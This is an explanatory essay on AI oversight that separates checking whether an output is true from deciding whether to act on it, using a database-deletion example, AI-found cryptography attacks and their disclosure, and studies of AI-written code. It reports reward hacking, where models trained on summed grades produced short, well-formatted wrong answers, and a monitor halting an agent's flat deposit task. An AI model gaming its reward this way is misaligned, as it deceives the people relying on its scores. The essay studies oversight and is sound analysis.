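# Separating the truth of an AI output from the safety of acting on it

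## Two questions about one output

AI oversight is the work of judging what an AI system produces and deciding what to do with it. People often do both with a single verdict, such as "approved", and much of the time this does no harm. But the two can need separate verdicts. Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text, to free up space in its customer database. The agent reports that 40,000 customer records are duplicates and proposes a command to delete them.

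An engineer can check whether the agent is right by comparing the records. If each of the 40,000 has a duplicate, the agent's statement is true.

Whether the shop should run the command depends on facts that have no bearing on whether the statement about duplicates is true. Old invoices may point to the duplicate copies, so that deleting the copies would leave thousands of invoices without a customer. Last night's backup may have failed. The employee who wanted more space may have no right to delete customer records.

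A *correctness check* tests whether an output is true or meets its specification. An *action check* tests whether someone should execute, release or follow the output, given the likely consequences and who has permitted it. The *overseer* is the person or system that makes these judgments.

The action check includes *authorisation*, which is permission for this action and its scope from someone entitled to give it. The US standards agency NIST defines the term more loosely, roughly as a right to access a system resource. That is too loose for an agent, which may hold a password that allows deletion although nobody has agreed to this deletion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an approval may also cover only an earlier version of an action. If a manager approves the deletion of 40,000 records, and the agent then widens its search and finds 52,000,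 the approval does not cover the larger deletion. A companion report on managing the risks of agents, in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), lists fresh authorisation for each action among its example practices, along with a way to roll back consequential actions.

*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods of judging AI work that is too hard for a person to judge unaided. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) explained the basic idea using a whole codebase written by a language model. A human reviewer will miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a line and to an input that breaks it, the reviewer only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. He also described an experiment in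 which people who saw AI-written critiques of a summary found more of its flaws.

Finding bugs and flaws is a correctness check, and researchers have proposed several ways to extend it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. *Recursive oversight* breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, which AI assistants help to answer. A *monitor* watches another AI's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for debate is still mostly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies apply monitors and similar controls to running agents.

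An output can be correct or incorrect, and acting on it can be safe or unsafe, which makes four combinations. A maps app can produce all four.

| | Safe to act on | Unsafe to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The app gives the quickest way to the station, along open roads. | The app gives the quickest way to the station, and it crosses a ford that is in flood. |
| Incorrect | The app lists a bakery as open. It is shut, and the walk there wastes ten minutes. | The app gives a bridge's weight limit as ten tonnes. The true limit is three, and the driver has an eight-tonne lorry. |

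An overseer who checks only correctness will handle the open road and the bridge properly, but will wrongly approve the ford and reject the trip to the bakery. These mistakes may be tolerable in a low-stakes setting, where no single error is a disaster. In other settings, the overseer needs a way to weigh the two kinds of uncertainty against each other.

### A rule for acting

Decision theory has a standard method: weigh each outcome by its probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the output is correct, $G$ the gain from acting on it if it is correct, and $L$ the loss if it is wrong. Let $h$ be the probability that acting causes some side harm whether or not the output is correct, and $H$ the cost of that harm. Not acting counts as zero. Then act only if

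$$qG - (1-q)L - hH > 0.$$

The correctness check supplies $q$. The action check covers everything else, including $L$, because the harm from a mistake depends on what someone does with the output.

Take the database clean-up, with invented but plausible numbers. The agent is very probably right about the duplicates, so $q = 0.99$. The freed space is worth little, so $G = 1$. Losing some real customer records would cost $L = 20$. There is one chance in a hundred that the deletion wrecks the invoices, $h = 0.01$, and that would cost $H = 1000$. The sum is

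$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.21.$$

The shop should not run the command. If the engineer compares every record and confirms that the agent is right about the duplicates, then $q = 1$ and the total rises by 0.21 to $-9$. It is still negative because the loss from the invoices is still 10. Rearranging the rule shows that acting is worthwhile only if $q$ exceeds $(L + hH)/(G + L)$, which is impossible here because that ratio is 30/21, or about 1.43, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

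A restorable backup can make the command worth running even though further proof about the duplicates cannot. If the backup cuts the loss from wrecked invoices from 1000 to 50, the total becomes $0.99 - 0.20 - 0.50 = 0.29$, and the command is worth running on the same evidence about duplicates. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the general principle, taken from older work on the value of information, that a check is worth making only if its result can change what happens next. Without the backup, checking the duplicates again could not change the decision about whether to run the command.

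The opposite case is a doubtful output that is safe to test. Say the agent's output is that a missing index may be slowing down the shop's website, and it proposes adding one to a spare copy of the database and measuring the speed. The diagnosis is probably wrong, with $q = 0.4$. A faster site is worth $G = 10$, a failed test wastes $L = 1$, and $h = 0$ because the engineer can throw the copy away. The sum is $4 - 0.6 = 3.4$, so the test is worth running. It would be worth running for any $q$ above 1/11, or about 0.091.

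*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold in one of its cases, about a student who may drop out. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should step in once the probability of dropping out reaches 0.091. If it waits until a student is more likely than not to drop out, it will miss most of the students worth helping.

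Researchers use simpler versions of the rule to decide when a model should answer a question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a requested confidence threshold sets the scores. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 0.85. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the same logic, known as Chow's rule, to agents that answer questions from clinical databases. Neither version has a term for side harm. That seems reasonable for short factual questions, where little happens besides the answer being right or wrong, but not for a delete command, which can do other damage.

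*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should decline to act, also examines how much an agent must see before it can tell that acting is a bad idea. Sometimes the request is enough, for instance if the employee mentions that the records belong to another department. In other cases, the agent has to read its tool descriptions and notice that the delete tool has no undo. Finding the invoices requires looking in the database, so an action check that reads only the request and the proposed command will miss them.

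The rule has two limits. First, it does not settle authorisation, because a positive total does not give an employee the right to delete another department's records. Second, not acting sometimes does considerable harm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor halts the whole process, which keeps the data private but loses the user the deposit. When a task is half finished, the overseer should compare continuing with the actual harm of stopping.

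### Where the probabilities come from

The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning ones that match observed frequencies. Of all the outputs to which a system gives a 99 per cent chance of being correct, about 99 in 100 should turn out correct. A payoff rule cannot produce calibration by itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* says that its own scoring rule encourages caution but does not ensure calibrated estimates. The clinical database agents calibrate their estimates before applying any threshold.

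How much calibration matters depends on which number is wrong. The website test is worth running even if the agent puts its chances at 0.4 when they are really 0.2. The clean-up decision is much more sensitive to errors in $h$. With the other numbers as before and no backup, running the command is worthwhile only if $h$ is below 0.00079, or about 1 in 1,270. To support a figure that low from experience alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the shop would need roughly 3,800 comparable deletions without an accident, which it will not have. It can test $q$ on a sample of records in an afternoon, but $h$ for rare and costly harms will usually be a guess.

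The stakes of a decision can also affect a model's estimate of what is true. Yamin and colleagues tested this on six small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model for the probability of an event from the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the costs of each kind of error, and asked for both a probability and a decision. Since the evidence was the same, the probability should not have changed. With plain prompting, it moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model had just stated.

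The same researchers then replaced one or both of the costs with irrelevant text. Without both costs, the evidence doesn't determine a decision, so the right response is to name what is missing and hold off deciding. With plain prompting, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11 to 43 per cent of items. For five of the six models, the best method used one fine-tuned model to check whether a problem stated all its costs and another to make the decision when it did. This method got 88 to 99 per cent of items right for those five.

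This is decent evidence for asking about truth before mentioning the stakes, at least with small models. Earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent, if imperfect, so the gain for them may be smaller. The experiment measured whether the models' decisions fit their own beliefs, which doesn't show whether those beliefs were accurate.

### What one score hides

Many systems reduce all of this to one number and use it as a training signal or a gate for release. In the clean-up example, the total was $-9.21$, almost all of it from the invoices. A second proposal with the same $G = 1$ and $L = 20$, no side harm, and an agent little better than a coin toss about the duplicates ($q = 0.514$) also totals $-9.21$. The first proposal needs a backup and the second needs a better search for duplicates, but an engineer who sees only the total cannot tell which fix is needed. A model trained on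 the total could keep improving at spotting duplicates, which would add at most 0.21 on the first proposal, and still wreck invoices.

Something close to this happens in real training runs. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems with a reward that added up three grades, for correctness, format and keeping to length. Within five training steps of one run, the combined score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because short, well-formatted wrong answers earned high rewards. Each grade was sensible, but adding them with fixed weights led to the loss of accuracy. One model averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks before training and 37.5 after training with fixed weights. When the weights shifted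 during training towards whichever grade was lagging, the same model reached 60.7. Yet the fixed-weight version had the higher plain average of the three grades, 75.4 to 66.8.

That case merges correctness with presentation, and OpenAI has similarly merged helpfulness with safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5, in which the reward on safety-related prompts is a helpfulness grade multiplied by a safety grade, each between 0 and 1. Multiplying is better than adding here because an answer graded 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. Above 0, the grades still trade off, so an answer graded 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets the same reward, 0.45, as one graded 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. When the researchers evaluated the trained models, they reported safety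 separately, and helpfulness only for the answers they had graded safe.

There is a case for using a single score. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, a simulated emergency department for testing AI agents, sets the reward to zero whenever an agent fails even one safety-critical criterion, so agents routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria and score nothing. Dent argues that no amount of competent work makes up for a lethal error, and that a reward that allowed this trade would teach agents to make it. But a zero looks the same whether the agent did nothing useful or did nearly everything right and then ordered a blood thinner for a patient with a suspected tear in the aorta. So Dent also labels every criterion by type, such as clinical correctness or safety, and uses the labels only to find out why an agent failed. On multi-step workflows, the two models he tested met roughly half of the individual criteria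 but passed only 1 per cent and 0 per cent of the time, so they would look incompetent if the score were the only record.

Release gates often report the merged score as a single word, such as "verified". Bhatia and Neuman object to how approval systems for agents use this word. It can mean that an action follows the rules, such as staying under budget and touching only permitted files, which software can check with a yes or no. It can also mean that the action is what the user wanted, which nobody can observe directly, even afterwards. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an explicitly uncertain estimate of how well the action fits the user's wishes. They also want systems to require more confidence when an action is harder to reverse. They concede that without ground truth about what users wanted, designers have to tune the estimate on user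 feedback, which partly measures what people will tolerate.

A yes-or-no decision eventually has to combine the separate terms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps them apart until the last step. Several overseers score each proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The differences between these scores add up to a penalty, and the system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus a weighted penalty. The weight goes up after a harmful outcome and down after a harmless one. An engineer can check afterwards whether an action lost on usefulness or on the overseers' concern. However, the penalty merges ratings of safer and less safe, because it counts the size of each difference and ignores the direction. It therefore also penalises an action that an overseer rates as much safer than doing nothing.

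### Where the questions overlap

Even when truth and safety are checked separately, the safety of an action can depend on whether the output is true. If the agent mistakes distinct customers for duplicates, its command deletes real customers' records.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent stored a customer's shipping address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72, and nothing has contradicted it since. If the parcel holds routine printed documents, the agent should send it. If it holds something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first, and should decline to ship if it cannot. For a rough calculation, we can count a delivery as worth 1 and take the 0.72 at face value, though Wang and colleagues recalibrate such figures first. If a lost parcel of documents costs 1, the total is $0.72 - 0.28 = 0.44$. If a lost valuable parcel costs 100, the total is $0.72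 - 28 = -27.28$. A phone call that raises $q$ to 0.999 brings the total for the valuable parcel up to about 0.9, so here, unlike with the invoices, more certainty about a fact makes the action worthwhile.

Even so, whether the phone call is worth making depends on the action. Wang and colleagues built a gate for agents on this principle. In a simulated tool-use environment, it cut the average cost of checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, and neither policy approved a harmful action. They also show that when the available check is unreliable and the potential loss is large enough, even a reassuring result would not justify going ahead, so the agent should decline without checking.

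The overlap makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Harm caused by the output being wrong belongs in $L$, and $h$ covers harm that would happen even if the output were right. If a side harm is more likely when the output is wrong, the rule needs one value of $h$ for right outputs and another for wrong ones.

The action check also involves questions of fact. "No invoice points to these records" is a statement about the database, and an engineer can test it in much the same way as the statement about duplicates. Some philosophers go further and hold that accepting a claim already involves considering its stakes. Whether or not they are right, these are two different statements, and an engineer who has only compared records for duplicates has tested only one of them.

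## Proved attacks on encryption and the decision to publish them

A proof that a computer has checked line by line is about as certain as an AI output can get, so it is a good case for seeing what the action check still has to do. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of encryption. An unreleased version of its Claude model found the results, and the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify mathematical reasoning. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice systems, and that the other three support their security.

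Much of the internet still relies on RSA and elliptic curves, two older families of methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when one does. *Post-quantum cryptography* refers to methods that should withstand quantum computers too. Many of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where certain points are extremely hard to find. NIST's two lattice standards in wide use or preparation are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both use *module lattices*, whose repeating structure makes them efficient but may also be exploitable. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, so a practical attack on it would be very serious.

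### What a proof checker settles

Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. In another project, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In its announcement, Anthropic quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Lean can check this, so nobody has to read the whole proof to be sure of it.

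Someone has to read the theorem, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches a paper's claim in English. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, but a theorem about a quantum attack needs definitions of the lattice problem, the computer and what counts as a step. A mistake in any of them could result in a valid proof of a different theorem. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), warned in July that Lean proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated. Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models have compared the formal statements for the lattice papers with the text. This gap is fairly small, because a person can close it by reading the definitions without the proofs.

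A much larger gap lies between the theorem and any system in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of cryptographers, several of whom saw the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component of the lattice and $k$ is the number of components. With $k$ fixed, this becomes $n^{O(\log n)}$. Cryptographers call such growth quasi-polynomial, and it is far slower than the exponential growth they want from an attack's cost.

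The $O$ stands for a constant that the formula leaves open. If we call it $c$, the cost is roughly

$$n^{c\log_2 n} = 2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use $n = 256$, so $\log_2 n = 8$ and the attack would take about $2^{64c}$ steps. The formula allows both $c = 1$ and $c = 16$. If $c$ were 1, the attack would take around $2^{64}$ steps, disastrously few for systems that should withstand well over $2^{100}$. If $c$ were 16, it would take $2^{1024}$ steps, and nobody could ever run it.

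The theorem also doesn't match how the standards scale the systems. Its improvement comes as $n$ grows, but the standards keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising $k$.

### From the theorem to advice

CIRG supplied the missing estimate on the day the papers came out. With help from AI models, its members optimised the attack and estimated how much computation it would need against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which means a $c$ of more than 15 in the rough formula above. Older attacks on the same standards need vastly less computation and are already infeasible in practice.

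For these reasons, the panel judged that the attack does not come close to compromising the standards. It expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever make a real system easier to break.

CIRG also recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography despite the new attack. A far smaller quantum computer than this attack needs could break RSA and elliptic curves, so anyone who delayed the move would be staying with the weaker option. As a hedge, the panel told organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems in which they can replace a scheme quickly. An overseer who knew only that a computer had verified an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM might well have mistakenly stopped installing ML-KEM.

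Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 1 December, Ryan agreed on behalf of the security firm Trail of Bits that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to the timelines it had already recommended (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

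On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Unlike CIRG, it published no cost estimate or other grounds for that confidence. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to the standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems, citing rapid advances in AI and quantum computing. By then, US officials were also worried about other discoveries.

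### HAWK, an attack that anyone could run

Four months earlier, Anthropic had faced an easier decision. HAWK was a digital signature scheme and, according to The Hacker News (2026), the only lattice-based one among the nine candidates that NIST had advanced in May to the third round of a competition. Nobody had deployed it. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work. Willison (2026) notes that it ran for 60 hours at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and that the humans intervened mainly to tell it not to give up.

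Green points out that this attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys, without needing a proof checker. He contrasts it with the other finding in the same announcement, a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, gave nobody a reason to change any software, and needs such an impractical amount of data that nobody can confirm it just by running it.

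Checking whether it was safe to publish the HAWK attack was also easy. HAWK had no users, so publication exposed no one, while silence might have let NIST standardise a weak scheme. Anthropic says that it told HAWK's designers in June, asked academics to confirm the finding, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and posted to NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) recounts that the designers confirmed the attack. They withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. In principle they could have tried to rescue it with larger keys, so the withdrawal was a judgement about whether HAWK was still worth having.

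### Discoveries that stayed private

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for US intelligence and also advises on protecting government systems. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once.

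Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. It kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which Whitehouse stressed was not optional. The British and US agencies agreed that the finding was real but gave different advice about pace.

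In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found them. They are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

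Secrecy also limits who can check correctness. Anyone can rerun Lean on the lattice proofs, and anyone could run the HAWK code. For the private discoveries, the public has to rely on the companies and a few officials to say whether the weaknesses are real and how dangerous they are.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common across the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is a reasonable guess by an expert. But as Matishak and Martin note, the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened the algorithms on its list, and none of them had been approved for national security systems.

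### Publish, delay or withhold

The main argument for publishing is that cryptographers trust a system when many people have publicly attacked it and failed. Now that the lattice attack is public, researchers anywhere can try to improve it while nobody has a quantum computer that could run it. CIRG wants AI companies to also share their failed attacks, because a list of systems that resisted attack helps people choose which ones to rely on.

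The reply is that attackers read the same papers, so publishing helps only if defenders can act on the warning in time. With the lattice attack, defenders probably have years. If the private discoveries include an attack that ordinary computers can run, criminals or spies could start using it on the day of publication, while US agencies have until 2035 to finish their migration. Those attackers could also decrypt traffic they had already recorded, which no later upgrade can protect.

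A delay gives reviewers time to establish what a result means. Anthropic showed the lattice results to members of CIRG on 16 November, so the alarming theorem and the reassuring cost estimate came out together. Had the theorem appeared alone, many readers would have assumed the worst. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, defends such delays, arguing that a verified proof does not by itself establish the security implications people attach to it.

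But the news leaked. Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, and Knodel concedes that even the launch of CIRG's website fed the speculation. She thinks commentators should have waited for the disclosure. That is fair, but a company planning a disclosure can't count on them to wait. A delay also has to be long enough for its purpose. Two weeks was enough to estimate the resources an attack would need, but it would be far too short to replace the elliptic curves in the world's browsers, phones and payment systems.

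The argument for withholding is that most people can protect themselves without knowing how an attack works. They need to know what to install, and the US agencies told them that without describing any attack. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, replies that other people will find the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said in a Reuters report published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, secrecy might give organisations a few extra months for a migration that will take years. That would still help if they used the time to upgrade their most important systems.

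On the public evidence, the companies and agencies have a weaker case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms than for withholding the method. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, but if Valsorda has guessed correctly, the official silence hides little from a competent attacker. If he is wrong, engineers who follow his reasoning may be replacing the wrong systems first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can knock important services offline.

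### Who gets to decide

Anthropic has explained its decisions only in outline. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for weaknesses before releasing a model so that defenders have time to act, and that they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They give no threshold of expected harm for withholding a result and no date for releasing the methods.

The government may soon take over more of the decision to publish. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Authorisation from the NSA is a problem, though, because a code-breaking agency can benefit from a weakness that few others know about. Soghoian would rather NIST spoke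 for the government and independent cryptographers were briefed and free to talk.

The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Unlike withholding a result, a pause also stops the companies from learning which systems hold up under attack, which CIRG had asked them to share.

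## Code review: passing the tests and being fit to merge

Many times a day, software projects decide whether to accept AI-written work, usually on much weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof. A developer who wants to change a shared program sends a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits (a *patch*) with a note explaining them. The project's *test suite*, a collection of small programs, runs the edited code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the patch and decides whether to *merge* it into the shared code.

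Passing the tests is evidence about how the code behaves, at least on the tested inputs. The decision to merge affects other contributors, who will build on the patch, and users, who will receive it with the next release. A patch can fix a bug perfectly and still be a bad one to merge, for instance because it duplicates an existing function, and whoever later changes one copy will need to know about the other. Merging also needs a maintainer's authorisation, and a user who lets a coding agent run a particular command has not agreed to merge the result.

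### What maintainers did with patches that passed

In March 2026, the AI evaluation group METR published a study of the gap between passing the tests and being fit to merge. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects that grades each patch automatically by running tests. The Decoder notes that AI companies regularly cite their scores on this benchmark.

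METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the grader, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

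Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. All of these pass the automated tests, but the maintainers accepted only about 68 per cent of them. METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

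Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the grader had wrongly rejected a fix for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that a maintainer can safely ignore most patches that fail and should treat a pass as a reason to review the patch.

The gap also greatly changes estimates of how much work an agent can do alone. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

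### Why the maintainers said no

METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. One reason, "core functionality", meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs. In these cases the tests failed as a check of correctness, because they missed an error that better tests could have caught.

"Breaks other code" meant that the patch damaged another part of the program. The fix may still be right, so this is closer to the side harm in the rule for acting, which has probability $h$ and size $H$. The distinction between a wrong fix and a side harm isn't sharp, because a project can also test whether its old features still work. "Code quality" covered patches that were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Such a patch may fully resolve the issue, but it makes the code harder to read and change later.

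METR charted these reasons for each model without stating percentages, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the gap each one explains. Its commentary describes a shift over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches rejected for core functionality than its predecessor, but also many more accepted. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

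Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The same article says newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 have mostly stopped failing on core functionality. If both are right, code quality, rather than breaking other code, explains most of the remaining gap for the newest models in the study.

Ritter also suggested that code quality is partly a matter of opinion. The human baseline partly supports this, since maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had once merged. But fussy reviewers would mark down human and AI patches alike, and METR's adjustment already allows for that. Fussiness could explain the remaining 24.2 points only if reviewers were harsher on AI patches, which is possible because some may have recognised the human patches from the project's history or guessed from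 the style that an AI had written the others.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. If every patch rated above 80 per cent counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the gap came from patches that were nearly ready, and the rest from patches that needed more than minor fixes.

Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments. The human patches in the baseline had already been revised this way. METR says that better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that a passing patch is often not ready to merge as it stands.

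The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers reviewed old issues without the automated checks they would normally run, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the AI patches. In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), a comparison on 18 larger tasks, reviewers counted a patch as complete only if it also came with adequate tests and documentation.

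The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24.2-point gap may not describe current models. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to extrapolate.

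### Code that works and lets attackers in

Security flaws can be more harmful than untidy code and harder to notice. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how often agents introduce these flaws. *Vibe coding* means describing the software you want in ordinary language and accepting what an agent writes with little review.

The researchers started with more than 20,000 patches that fixed security holes in open-source projects, and kept only those that were for Python projects and included new or changed tests. For each patch, they went back to the version of the project just before the fix, which still had the hole. An AI agent deleted the code for the affected feature, and a second agent wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. A third agent compared the request with the secure version of the code, line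 by line, to make sure the request covered everything the secure version did.

This gave the researchers two sets of tests. The project's existing tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the fix checked whether the vulnerability was closed. The researchers confirmed that the old human-written version passed the feature tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both. People also checked every security test and rewrote any that would have failed a secure solution only because it was implemented differently. The benchmark has 186 tasks and covers 79 types of weakness.

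Zhao and colleagues ran four models in three agent frameworks, which are the programs that let a model read files, run code and revise its work. These are the results for SWE-agent, the framework behind the highest score on each set of tests:

| Model | Worked | Worked and passed the security tests | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
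| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35% |

Claude 4 Sonnet produced about 106 working solutions, and about 84 of them had a security hole. The true number of insecure solutions could be higher, because the average task has only three or four security tests, and they are designed to detect the hole that somebody already found.

A model's score on the functional tests was a poor guide to its security. The last column can mislead because each model solved different tasks, so the researchers also compared the models on the tasks that all four had solved. Averaged over the frameworks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure 30.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the four, although it had the lowest functional score. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional score, but its solutions were secure 18.3 per cent of the time. A company that chose its coding agent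 by functional tests alone would have picked the model most likely to leave a vulnerability in a working feature.

One of the tasks Claude failed was to write the function that Django, a framework for building websites, uses to check a password at login. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and the scrambling is deliberately slow, so checking a guess takes a noticeable amount of time. If a site scrambled guesses only for real accounts, anyone could find out which usernames exist by timing the replies, so Django does the same slow work when the account doesn't exist.

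Some real accounts have no usable password, and for these the agent's function immediately returned "no match". The answer is correct, since no password can match, and the functional tests passed. But the reply is faster than for a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker can time the replies to find real accounts and then target their owners with phishing messages. The secure version returns the same answer after a deliberate delay. Training a model on the functional tests alone would reward both versions equally.

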